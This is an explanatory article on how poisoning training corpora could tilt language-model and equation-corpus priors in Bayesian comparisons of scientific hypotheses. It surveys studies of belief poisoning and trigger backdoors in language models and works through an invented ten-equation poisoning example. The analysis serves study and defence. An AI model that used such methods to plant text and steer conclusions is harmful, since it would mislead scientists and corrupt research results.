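# Poisoning the Text Corpora Behind Language-Model Priors over Scientific Hypotheses

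## Priors, likelihoods and training corpora

Language models are trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. Scientists often have several candidate theories for the same measurements, and they need a starting estimate of how plausible each one is before they weigh the measurements. Some research software now gets this estimate from a language model, which can supply one because its training text includes textbooks, papers and web pages on the subject. Some systems score candidate equations by their resemblance to equations in physics texts, and others ask a model to rate hypotheses stated in words.

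Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a training collection to change what a model learns from it. When a language model supplies the prior for a comparison of scientific theories, anyone who can add text to its training collection could, at least in principle, tilt the comparison toward a favoured theory without altering any measurements. The effect would depend on how much the prior still counts once the data are in, which can be calculated exactly with Bayes's rule.

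### Bayes's rule in odds and in logarithms

A hypothesis is a candidate theory, equation or claim that competes with rivals over the same data. Its prior is the probability that a person or program gives it before considering those data, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. With two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and data D, the rule is simplest in odds, meaning the ratio of one probability to the other:

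P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂) × P(H₁) / P(H₂)

The bar reads "given". On the left are the posterior odds and at the far right the prior odds. The ratio between them is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and adding 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

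Suppose a detector counts rare particles. Theory A predicts an average of 3 a day, theory B an average of 6, and on the first day the detector counts 3. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent rare events, the probability of counting exactly 3 is 0.224 if the average is 3 and 0.089 if it is 6. The Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favour of A, or 0.92 nats. A physicist who began with even odds now gives A a probability of about 72%. A colleague who began at 4 to 1 for B (1.39 nats in B's favour) ends at about 1.6 to 1 for B after the same count.

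More data shrink the disagreement. If the detector runs for ten days and counts 30 particles, the log Bayes factor grows to 9.2 nats, and only someone who began with odds of about 10,000 to 1 or more for B would still favour B. A poisoner would try to cause a prior shift, which is the change, in nats, that planted text makes to the log prior odds between two hypotheses. A prior shift of 1 nat is just enough to turn the even-handed physicist from A to B after one day of counting, but after ten days it takes more than 9 nats.

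Kass and Raftery (1995), in their widely cited review *Bayes Factors*, describe a Bayes factor below 3 as barely worth mentioning, one from 3 to 20 as positive support, one from 20 to 150 as strong and anything higher as very strong. These boundaries are about 1, 3 and 5 nats. A shift of 3 nats in the prior log-odds against a hypothesis would therefore cancel any support from the data up to a Bayes factor of about 20, where "strong" begins.

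Many theories leave some quantity unspecified, so their term in the Bayes factor must be averaged over its possible values. Suppose theory C holds only that the daily average lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally plausible. Averaging the probability of a count of 3 over that range gives 0.099, which is the evidence for C. The Bayes factor favors A over C by about 2.3, even though C fits the count as well as A does when its average is set to 3. The spread of plausible values within C is also a prior, over a parameter. Planted text could affect that prior too, but the weights on the hypotheses are the simpler target.

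A scientist comparing two theories can avoid choosing prior weights by starting at even odds. Kass and Raftery trace the Bayes factor to Harold Jeffreys, who in the 1930s assigned a prior of one-half to the hypothesis under test. The scientist can also report only the Bayes factor, which does not depend on the prior odds. Neither approach helps a program that searches an infinite list of possible equations and has to return one. Equal prior probabilities would each be zero, so some rule must favour some candidates over others, and a language model looks like an attractive way to supply that rule.

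### Two things called likelihood

Statisticians call P(D | H), the probability of the data if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood of that hypothesis. The term is confusing because "likelihood" means probability in everyday English. CERN's *What is the likelihood function* explains that the analyst fixes the observed data, varies the hypothesis, and sees how the probability of the data changes. The results are not probabilities of the hypotheses, so they need not add up to 1. In the detector example, the likelihoods of A and B are 0.224 and 0.089, which do not. Ronald Fisher chose the word in the 1920s to distinguish this quantity from the probability of a hypothesis.

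Researchers who build language models also use "likelihood" to mean the probability that a model assigns to a string of words. "Text probability" is a less ambiguous name for it. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occur. The sum of their natural logarithms is the logarithm of the text probability, in nats.

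In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence claiming that HP printers use ink more efficiently than Epson printers with the probability it assigned to the reverse claim. They counted the more probable sentence as the model's preference. Using this score to draw conclusions about the printers themselves requires assuming that text worth believing is also text to which the model assigns high probability.

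Using a language model for the prior often rests on the assumption that the probability of the words stating a hypothesis can serve as P(H), the probability that the hypothesis is true. P(D | H) takes the hypothesis as given, whereas a text probability treats the words that state it as the outcome. Someone who puts the text probability in place of P(H) can still carry out the rest of the Bayesian calculation as usual.

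When a model's text probabilities are used to compare theories, the result depends on scoring conventions that have nothing to do with science. Suppose a model assigns a log probability of −42 nats to a 12-token statement of theory A and −45 nats to a 15-token statement of theory B. The sums favor A by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1, but the per-token averages favor B, at −3.0 nats to A's −3.5. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, use sums for one of their tests and averages for another, and warn that the two scales are not comparable.

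Using text probability as a prior over hypotheses has a respectable basis. An old principle gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and one way to make it exact is to measure simplicity by description length. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the hypothesis's description length in bits, so each further bit halves the weight. Text probability also corresponds to a description length, since an efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable strings. Bengio notes that his scheme gives a higher prior to theories already present in human writing, because a reference to a known paper is shorter than a full statement of a new theory.

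Unlike a chatbot, the system Bengio proposes would weigh every hypothesis against data. He expects the likelihood to rule out bad theories found on the internet, however often people repeat them. This protects against a planted theory only if the data contradict it, and Bengio states that he assumes the data are genuine and free of systematic errors.

### How a corpus becomes a set of weights

The training corpus is the text a model learns from. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program has the model predict each next token in stretches of the corpus. When the model gives the true next token a low probability, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in their experiments, roughly 5% of the data used to train the open model family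 they copied.

Because training rewards matching the corpus, patterns in the corpus become the model's probabilities. Suppose an idealised model reproduces frequencies exactly, and its corpus contains 90 documents backing theory A and 10 backing theory B. The log prior odds are 2.2 nats in favour of A, and 80 planted documents backing B would bring them to zero. On an obscure question with 9 documents against 1, eight planted documents would have the same effect. Real models do not simply count documents. They also generalise from related text, and wording and repetition affect what they learn, so this example shows the direction of the effect but is not a reliable guide to its size. It suggests why a little-discussed scientific question might be an easier target than a famous one.

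In a second stage, instruction tuning, developers turn the raw text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and usually also on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often check this smaller dataset by hand, while nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus. That makes pretraining the natural entry point for an outsider. In their experiments, instruction tuning removed the effects of only one of the four pretraining attacks they tried.

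### Poisoning with and without a trigger

In machine learning, poisoning means tampering with the data from which a system learns, which need not be text. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who deletes or duplicates observations before a statistician analyses them. The attacker multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a weight (0 if it is deleted, 1 if it is kept, 2 or more if it is duplicated), choosing weights that pull the posterior toward a target. In their experiments, deleting a handful of observations could flip a decision.

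A day on which the detector records no counts adds 3 nats in favour of A, so an attacker who favours B would delete that day. The deletion changes the log Bayes factor, and a colleague with the original records could find the gap. Planted text changes the log prior odds instead and leaves the records complete. A nat from either source changes the log posterior odds by the same amount.

Poisoning attacks on language models take two forms. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally. In their experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when the prompt contained the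 trigger. Belief poisoning makes the model favour a claim in ordinary use, without a trigger.

Belief poisoning is the form that matters for priors because it works without a secret phrase, which a scientist asking a model to weigh two theories would have no reason to type. Anyone who asks the model the right question can therefore observe the planted preference. But to detect the poisoning, they would have to know which question to ask and what the model would have answered without it.

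### From planted text to a scientific conclusion

The whole attack would run in four steps:

1. Someone writes documents that favour a chosen hypothesis and puts them where collectors of training text may find them.
2. The documents survive the collectors' filters and enter a training corpus.
3. A model trained on that corpus gives the hypothesis more weight against its rivals.
4. A system that uses the model's weights as priors reaches a different scientific conclusion from the same data.

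No published experiment appears to run all four steps in sequence. The first step, posting text on the open web, needs no demonstration, and researchers have studied each of the later steps, or something close to it, separately.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how often material that outsiders add to web pages, such as reader comments, would pass through a complete data-preparation pipeline. It estimates that more would get through than earlier poisoning experiments needed. The estimates cover only one openly released filtering system, and they may be too high where sites block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of the page does not show.

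The evidence that planted text moves a model's preferences is firmer, because several groups have tested this by training models. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data in which an attacker controlled one token in a thousand. The planted text argued for one product in each of 50 pairs and for the wrong answer in each of 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After instruction tuning, the models leaned consistently toward the planted side. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports similar shifts when pretraining continues on poisoned text, and finds that they persist when the question is reworded.

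These tests mostly record whether a preference flipped, but the log form of Bayes's rule requires knowing how far it moved. Tian and Rizoiu measured this by training small models on repeated false statements about capital cities. In the smallest model, after 500 false statements per country, some facts still passed a direct test, meaning the true capital scored higher than the false one. For those same facts, however, the false capital's score relative to the true one had moved from −18.4 to −0.15 nats per token. Their measure covers only the names of cities, and nobody has shown that a scientific hypothesis, which takes a sentence or an equation to state, would move nearly as much.

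The nearest case for the final step used a different route of attack. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets on topics such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, then made them available to AI research agents, which are programs that search for data, analyse them and write up a result. In 49.56% of 450 runs the agent's report carried the planted finding with no warning attached, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. This is good evidence that automated research can deliver a conclusion chosen by an outsider. But the agents fetched the poisoned data online while they worked, and Gyevnár and colleagues state explicitly that their attack does not go through the training data, so in Bayesian terms it falsified the data D and left the prior P(H) unchanged.

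## Priors over equations learned from physics texts

How a corpus becomes a prior is easiest to see in symbolic regression, where a corpus can be as small as 161 equations and a person can work out the prior by counting. A symbolic regression program searches for a formula that fits the data by combining variables, adjustable constants and operators such as +, × and sin, whereas in ordinary regression a scientist chooses the formula, such as a straight line, and the program only finds the numbers that fit it to the data.

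Goodness of fit alone is not enough to choose between equations. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that a polynomial of degree N − 1 passes exactly through any N data points. A long enough formula can therefore match any dataset, including its noise, and will usually predict new measurements badly. Most symbolic regression programs plot accuracy against complexity and let the user choose a compromise. Desmond objects that this procedure does not specify how much extra accuracy justifies adding an operator.

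Bayes's rule puts accuracy and simplicity on one scale. The equation f with the highest posterior, given data D, is the one with the lowest value of

−log P(f) − log P(D | f)

The first term comes from the prior on the equation's form and the second from the evidence, so the difference between two equations' totals is the log of their posterior odds.

The first term needs a prior, and Desmond's own method computes it from the equation itself. Any equation can be drawn as a tree, with one operator at the top, its arguments below it, and variables and constants at the ends of the branches. If the tree has k nodes and uses n distinct symbols, there are nᵏ ways to fill it in, so it takes k log n nats to specify one of them. The formula θ₀xˣ, where θ₀ is an adjustable constant, has five nodes and four distinct symbols (×, θ, x and "to the power of"), so specifying its structure takes 5 log 4,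 or 6.9 nats. This prior uses no corpus, so nobody can poison it. It also gives xˣ a relatively high probability, although physicists almost never write xˣ.

### From operator counts to an n-gram model

In 2020 Roger Guimerà and colleagues published the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that took its prior from existing equations. According to *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), they collected mathematical expressions from Wikipedia and tuned the prior until equations drawn from it contained each operator about as often as the Wikipedia expressions did. An equation made of common operators therefore had a higher prior probability than one made of rare operators.

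This prior ignores where an operator sits in the equation. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) compares sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) with sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)). Each has two sines, one plus sign and two variables, so a prior that only counts operators gives them the same probability. A physicist would expect the sum of sines far more often, because waves often add together and the sine of a sine is rare.

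Bartlett and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with an n-gram model, an old and simple kind of language model that predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Their words are operators, and the words "before" an operator are the ones above it in the tree. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole tree T is exactly

P(T) = P(level 0) × P(level 1 | level 0) × P(level 2 | levels 0 and 1) × …

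where level 0 is the top of the tree. Two approximations make this manageable. Each operator depends only on its nearest n − 1 ancestors, and groups of siblings (arguments of the same operator) at the same level are independent of one another. That leaves

P(T) ≈ the product, over all sibling groups, of P(siblings | nearest n − 1 ancestors)

The model predicts the left sibling in a pair first, then the right one given the left. Bartlett and colleagues compared n = 1, 2 and 3 on all equations of up to ten nodes built from a small set of operators. Knowing an operator's parent changed the probabilities a great deal, but also knowing its grandparent changed them much less, so they chose n = 2.

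The two sine formulas now separate. Writing x for either variable, the factors are:

- sum of sines: P(+) × P(sin, sin | +) × P(x | sin) × P(x | sin)
- nested sine: P(sin) × P(sin | sin) × P(+ | sin) × P(x, x | +)

The prior probability of an equation with nested sines includes the factor P(sin | sin), the probability that the argument of a sine is itself a sine, which is tiny in any ordinary collection of physics equations.

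It should not be zero, however, or no amount of data could ever rescue an equation with an unfamiliar combination in it. Bartlett and colleagues handle this with a rule that Slava Katz devised for speech recognition in 1987, known as back-off. For n = 2 it has two cases, where C counts occurrences in the corpus:

- if the corpus contains the pair: P(child | parent) = d × C(parent, child) / C(parent)
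- if it does not: P(child | parent) = α × P(child)

The discount d slightly lowers the observed frequencies to leave some probability for unseen parent-child pairs. The weight α distributes that probability among them according to how common each child is in the whole corpus. Back-off lets planted equations affect the prior indirectly, because extra copies of an operator anywhere in the corpus raise its probability even under parents it has never appeared with.

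The corpus has 161 equations. A hundred come from a standard test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, 20 from other physics textbooks, and 41 from pages linked to Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people.

Tests on artificial data showed that the corpus affects which formulas a learned prior favors. Bartlett and colleagues generated noisy data from five benchmark formulas and checked whether each scoring method could recover the original formula. When the formula was √x, the k log n score always found it. The scores that used the learned prior often ranked √x third, which the researchers think is probably because powers are more common than square roots in the 161 equations. When the formula was a curve that levels off exponentially, a shape with many uses in science, the learned prior found it with fewer data points than the other methods needed.

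### The expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues then turned to a real problem, how fast the universe has expanded over its history. They used data from 1,590 supernovae to look for a formula for the square of the expansion rate as a function of x, which is 1 plus the redshift (the stretching of light by expansion). Larger x means earlier times. The standard model of cosmology gives θ₀ + θ₁x³, which is not among the 161 equations. The constant represents dark energy, and the x³ term represents matter, which was denser in the past.

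They scored the candidates twice, first with the k log n term and then with the learned prior in its place, and kept the rest of the score the same. The table lists the four best equations from each scoring and how far each one's score is from the best. It omits absolute-value signs.

| Rank | With k log n | Nats behind | With the learned prior | Nats behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀xˣ | – | x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ | – |
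| 2 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 0.78 | (2x² + 1/x)/θ₀ | 1.40 |
| 3 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | 0.83 | (x² + 2x)/θ₀ | 1.63 |
| 4 | θ₀x^(x^θ₁) | 0.91 | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 1.72 |

With the learned prior, xˣ drops out of the top four and the standard cosmological formula enters it. Most physicists would call that an improvement, and the supernova data were unchanged. The results were more mixed when Bartlett and colleagues also changed the prior on the constants. The formula then ranked first was θ₀ raised to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x), which they call "somewhat unappealing". They suggest that the n-gram covers too few operators at a time, or that the cause is a known flaw of back-off, which can give too high a probability to an unseen phrase made of two common pieces.

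The learned prior also reflects notational habits in its training corpus. Dividing by θ₀ and multiplying by θ₀ give the same family of curves, since θ₀ can take any value, yet the prior favours x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ over x(2x + 1/x) × θ₀ by 0.41 nats. Bartlett and colleagues remark that a different corpus could reverse this preference.

### Ten planted equations

The following invented example illustrates how far someone could deliberately push such a prior. It leaves out discounting and back-off to keep the arithmetic short.

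Suppose a parent operator occurs 40 times in the corpus, twice with a particular child below it. This pattern has probability 2/40, or 0.05. Someone then adds ten equations, each containing the pattern once and the parent nowhere else. The probability rises to 12/50, or 0.24, which adds log(0.24/0.05) = 1.57 nats to an equation's log prior each time it uses the pattern. An equation that uses it twice gains 3.14 nats.

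The log prior of a rival equation that puts a different child under the same parent falls by log(50/40), or 0.22 nats, per use, because that child's count stays the same while the total rises from 40 to 50. A child that sat under the parent in 12 of the original 40 places was at first six times as probable as the planted pattern, but afterwards both have 12 places out of 50. The prior therefore shifts by 1.79 nats toward an equation that uses the planted pattern once, relative to an otherwise identical equation that uses this rival child.

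Shifts of this size could change which equation ranks first in the cosmology test. Bartlett and colleagues list the top four equations under each of three scores that use the learned prior, and the nine runners-up trail their leaders by 0.16 to 2.19 nats. These gaps are not pure Bayes factors but differences in total score, which includes the prior, so a prior shift adds directly to them. If a runner-up used the planted pattern once and its leader used neither the pattern nor its parent, the 1.57-nat shift would put the runner-up ahead in four of the nine cases, and two uses would do so in all nine.

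The fully Bayesian version of the score penalizes an equation by a quarter of log N for each extra adjustable constant, where N is the number of data points. For 1,590 supernovae, that penalty is 1.84 nats. Using the planted pattern once would nearly offset the penalty for an extra constant that the data do not need.

The effect depends heavily on how rare the parent operator is. If the parent occurred 400 times, with the child below it in 20 of those places, the starting probability would still be 0.05, but ten planted equations would raise it only to 30/410, a gain of 0.38 nats. Ten equations would also make up about 6% of the enlarged corpus, far more than the one token in a thousand that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker. Nobody appears to have tried the experiment on the real 161 equations, though it would take little work because Bartlett and colleagues have published both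 the equations and the code.

### Inflation and dark matter haloes

Physicists have since applied the same kind of prior to open questions. *Optimal inflationary potentials* (Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) used it to study cosmic inflation, a burst of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe. Each theory of inflation has a potential, a formula for the energy of the field that drove the expansion. Theorists have proposed potentials for forty years, but there are only a few measurements to test them against. Sousa and colleagues used three: the size of the early density ripples, how that size varies with scale, and an upper limit on primordial gravitational waves. With so little data, the choice among potentials depends heavily on the prior.

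The prior was learned from 45 or 58 published potentials catalogued in the *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris*, with the number depending on which operators were allowed. Without the learned prior, the best-scoring potential was e^(−e^(e^(e^φ))), where φ is the strength of the field, a nested exponential unlike anything theorists had proposed. With the learned prior, it dropped out of the top ten, so the prior must have raised the penalty on its structure by at least 6.6 nats.

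The clearest case is the Starobinsky potential, a standard candidate that also describes inflation driven by the Higgs field. In the search with 58 catalogue entries, it ranked 1,272nd under the k log n prior and 12th under the learned prior. Its misfit to the data scored −12.63 nats under both priors, so no check of the fit could have detected the change in rank. The rank changed only because the potential's structure term fell from 17.51 nats to 12.64 and its competitors' structure terms also changed.

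The data still limit how much the prior can change the ranking. The simple potential θ₀φ² predicts far too many gravitational waves, and its misfit is 44.7 nats worse than that of the leading potential. It ranks only 5,401st under the learned prior, even though its structural penalty of 4.67 nats is one of the lowest in the tables. Closing the gap in misfit would take about 28 uses of a pattern worth 1.57 nats, but the formula has only four nodes.

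A catalogue of published potentials contains what theorists thought worth writing down, so a prior learned from it reflects fashion as well as physics. Sousa and colleagues see this partly as an opportunity. They suggest restricting the corpus to potentials with properties a theorist wants, such as a natural way for inflation to end by reheating the universe, and using the resulting prior to reorder the candidates. They note that this would work only if those properties leave a strong trace in the structure of the formulas, which nobody has established. A poisoner would also shape the prior by controlling what the corpus contains, but would do so covertly.

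More data should weaken the prior's influence, and the latest application is a good test of this. In *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2026) searched 134,239 distinct formulas for one that describes how the density of matter changes with distance from the centre of a galaxy cluster. Their data were measurements of how 149 clusters bend the light of galaxies behind them, and they reused the Feynman and Wikipedia equations for the learned prior. The terms for the fit and the constants grow with the number of clusters, while the structure term does not. They report that the learned prior made "only minor differences" to the final ranking, and they continued without it.

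Their own figures are a reason for some caution about that conclusion. The same formula came first with and without the learned prior, but the one in fourth place fell to 20th. The misfit and constants terms add up to 824.9 nats for the leader and 824.8 for the runner-up, so the leader's 1.6-nat margin under the k log n prior comes entirely from the structure term. Under the learned prior the margin grows to 8.2 nats, because the runner-up's structure is much less like the equations in the corpus. A large dataset pushes bad formulas hundreds of nats down the list, but it does little to separate two formulas that fit about equally well, so their order depends on the prior.

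### A corpus short enough to read

In their June 2026 survey, Reuter and de Franca describe the n-gram prior as "sensitive to the corpus of equations". They worry that it can steer a search away from reasonable equations that look unlike anything in the corpus. They also note that Bartlett and colleagues tested it only for choosing among a limited, fully listed set of equations, and call for further experiments. Neither they nor the groups that built these priors discuss anyone tampering with the corpus.

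For now, tampering would be hard to hide, because a physicist could read all 161 equations in an afternoon, look up their sources, and recompute the ranking with any of them left out. The 41 equations from Wikipedia are the most exposed because anyone can edit its pages. But Bartlett and colleagues picked them from well-known named equations, so an unfamiliar one would stand out.

Reading the equations would not catch every planted one, because a planted equation can be correct. Ten genuine equations that all contain the favoured pattern would shift the prior as far as ten invented ones with that pattern. To catch them, a reader would have to ask why those ten were included and not ten others, which can be answered for a corpus of only 161 equations.

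A large language model's corpus is too large for one person to read. Even the reduced corpus that Zhang and colleagues used would take more than 500 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

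## How large language models weight hypotheses stated in words

An n-gram prior is a table of counts, so anyone can look up the entry that makes the sine of a sine improbable. Training a large language model instead adjusts billions of internal numbers, none of which is the weight on a claim such as "health is a strong predictor of lifespan". To get that weight, a research program can score the sentence that states the hypothesis, count how often the model proposes the hypothesis, or ask the model whether it is true. Depending on the method, planted text would have to change the sentence's score, how often the model proposes the hypothesis, or the model's answer.

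### Scoring the sentence

Scoring uses the probability that a language model assigns to the wording of a hypothesis as its prior. The program writes each candidate as a sentence, puts it after a neutral opening such as "The best explanation is that", and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose three explanations for why fish died in a lake score −30, −32 and −35 nats. Rescaled to add up to 1, their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The program then adds each candidate's log evidence to its log prior and compares the totals, much as Bartlett and colleagues did with equations.

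None of the systems described below calculates a language model's prior probability for a hypothesis. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, define their prior as a language model's distribution over text but never calculate it for any hypothesis, because they consider the calculation intractable. The probability of one exact sentence is easy to calculate if the model's owner reveals the token probabilities, but it is hard to add up the probabilities of every sentence that would express the same hypothesis. Kevin Ellis (2023) avoided this calculation by having a language model propose concepts in words and fitting the prior over them to human judgments collected in experiments.

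Scoring only one phrasing of each hypothesis can badly distort the result. Suppose ten sentences express hypothesis A equally naturally, and the model gives each of them probability p. Hypothesis B has one standard wording, with probability 5p. A program that scores one sentence per hypothesis favours B by 5 to 1, but adding up all the phrasings favours A by 2 to 1, a difference of 2.3 nats in the log odds.

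Longer wording also lowers a hypothesis's weight, since each extra token multiplies the text probability by a number below 1. Part of this penalty is justified, because "the lake contains lead and mercury" cannot be more probable than "the lake contains lead". But "the lake, it turns out, contains lead" makes the same claim as the shorter sentence. If the extra words lower the log probability by 6 nats, its odds fall by a factor of about 400 for no scientific reason. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens removes much of the penalty, including the justified part.

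Even a perfect sum over phrasings would measure how likely people are to write a claim, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. Many articles contain the sentence "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and then deny it, and each one can raise the sentence's text probability. People also rarely write down what everyone knows, so a well-known truth can have a low text probability.

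Planted text could move a scored prior just by making one string of tokens more predictable relative to its rival. Repetition can do that even if no document argues for the claim. In Tian and Rizoiu's work, false statements about capital cities shifted scores of this kind. The attacker's difficulty is guessing the wording, because repeating one sentence would probably have less effect on the score of a paraphrase.

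### Counting what the model proposes

A program can have the model generate many hypotheses and treat the frequent ones as probable, without scoring any of them. Different wordings of the same hypothesis then count toward one total, provided they are identified as equivalent.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured a prior in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*. They prompted a model for hypotheses about what makes one scientific paper appear stronger than another, without showing it any papers, and collected 20 hypotheses in each of 250 runs. They used a second model to identify hypotheses that expressed the same idea, and weighted each idea by how often it appeared. The second model's classifications correlated at 0.70 with a cruder keyword match, so merging the phrasings introduces some error.

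Theoretical rigour came up often in these runs, but when the model compared real pairs of papers, hypotheses about storytelling and about a paper's links to other literatures explained more of the differences in review scores. Reviewers' written comments correlated at 0.49 with the model's prior, but at −0.14 with what it favoured after seeing the pairs. In this case, at least, the sampled prior was closer to what reviewers write than to what they score highly. A poisoner can only supply writing, so planted text imitates what reviewers write.

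A sampled prior can also affect the result without anyone counting it. Zhang, Lian and Li's program searches for a rule in plain English that predicts labels or numbers from inputs. It has one language model apply the rule and another, which they call the optimizer, rewrite it:

1. The program calls the optimizer several times with the same vague instruction, such as "You are designed to do regression", and the same small batch of data. It varies the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Each call returns one rule.
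2. The model applies each rule to a fresh batch, and the program computes a likelihood from the errors. In classification, a correct prediction contributes a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05.
3. The optimizer sees the errors and proposes a rewritten rule.
4. If the rewrite fits the batch at least as well, the program accepts it. If not, the program accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
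5. After many rounds, the program averages the predictions of the surviving rules.

The starting rules are not a pure sample from the prior, because the optimizer already has a batch of data when it writes them. Step 4 departs from Bayes's rule in a more important way. The standard method, Metropolis–Hastings, also multiplies by the ratio of the two rules' priors and corrects for some rewrites being more likely than their reverse. Zhang, Lian and Li drop both factors because they cannot calculate either, and they acknowledge that the results only approximate the posterior.

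The consequence is easiest to work out with only two rules, A and B, compared on the same data every time. Suppose the optimizer turns A into B in 30% of its attempts and B into A in 10%. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, which gives

odds of B over A = (likelihood of B / likelihood of A) × (0.30 / 0.10)

The ratio of proposal rates plays the role of the prior odds in Bayes's rule. Here it favours B by 3 to 1, or 1.1 nats, even though nobody assigned B a higher prior.

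The data can easily outweigh a preference of this size. Each additional wrong prediction lowers a rule's log-likelihood by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats. In one test, the hidden rule was whether the sum of a number's digits is even. A version of the program that also weights rules by their fit predicted every test label correctly in every run, while an unweighted vote among separate runs was right 67.2% of the time. The proposal rates decide the outcome mainly when two rules make the same number of mistakes. Planted text would therefore have to make the optimizer write the favoured rule more often, or its rival less often, when the two fit about equally well.

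### When every proposal starts equal

A program can also remove the advantage of frequency. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, by Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), a language model suggests candidate equations and a numerical program weighs them. Their example is a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Each possibility corresponds to a family of equations with unknown constants, and the first measurements may fit both.

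The numerical program estimates the evidence for each family by averaging over its unknown constants, using fixed priors that do not come from text. It gives every family in the pool the same prior weight, so a family's posterior probability is its evidence divided by the pool's total evidence. It then chooses the experiment expected to reveal most about the families and their constants. In the enzyme case, adding a large amount of the competing molecule would distinguish the two explanations. After each result, the language model receives the updated weights and a record of where the predictions went wrong, and proposes more families. Only a fixed number of families, those with the highest evidence, stay in the pool.

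The program removes duplicates, so proposing a family ten times has the same effect as proposing it once. Text can still affect which families enter the pool. A family outside the pool has a weight of zero, and the experiments may never reveal that it is missing because they are chosen to separate families inside the pool. Yuh and colleagues note that the true family may not be in the pool.

Planted text that adds a false family would achieve little, since that family would still have to win on the data. Keeping a true family out would do more damage. If the model has a 5% chance of suggesting the true family in each of 40 independent proposals, the family has an 87% chance of being considered at least once. If planted text cut the 5% to 0.5%, that chance would fall to 18%. Nobody has tested whether planted text can suppress a proposal. Suppressing one looks harder than promoting one, particularly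 as the program keeps giving the model feedback on where the current families fail.

Yuh and colleagues also withheld the task descriptions and variable names on three of their four benchmarks to test whether the program could discover equations from observations rather than from hints about the subject. Doing so would weaken many planted claims, because a document about enzymes would have little effect when the prompt contains only numbers and anonymous variables. But it would also keep the model from using accurate knowledge about enzymes, which is a large part of the reason for using a language model.

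### Asking the model what it believes

The third way to get a weight is to ask the model. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a program that receives a dataset without a research question, generates hypotheses about it, writes code to test them, and follows up the results that change the model's answers most. It asks the model 30 times before each test whether the hypothesis is true, and 30 times afterward with the results in the prompt.

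The program turns the counts into a Beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1 that grows narrower as the counts increase. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before the test and k₂ times after it, the averages are

prior = (1 + k₁) / 32

posterior = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / 62

With 24 "true" answers before the test and 3 after it, the belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45. Because the belief crosses 0.5, the program counts the result as a surprise and explores related hypotheses. In a study with annotators who held advanced degrees in technical subjects, 67% of the results that counted as surprises for the model also surprised the annotators.

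These formulas treat the model's answers as observations, which limits how far data can move the posterior. Suppose all 30 answers are "true" before the test, and the results are so decisive that all 30 are "false" afterwards. The posterior is 31/62, or 0.5, and a dataset a hundred times larger would not change it. In the detector example, by contrast, ten days of counting overcame prior odds of thousands to one. A February 2026 update to the program lets researchers give the later answers more weight. If each counts three times, the posterior in the same case is 0.25.

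The update also tests whether the explicit calculation is necessary. Agarwal and colleagues used the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", to which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a prior of 0.96. They then showed the model 25 facts supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it. When they asked for its belief directly, the model answered 0.51, as if it had no prior. When the program explicitly combined the earlier and later answers, it got 0.74.

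This example covers one hypothesis and one model, so it cannot show how often models discard their priors. With perfectly balanced evidence (a Bayes factor of 1), Bayes's rule would leave the belief at 0.96. The explicit update instead lowered it to 0.74, which reduced the log odds from 3.2 nats to about 1.0. A program designed to use a prior should still combine it with the evidence explicitly, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

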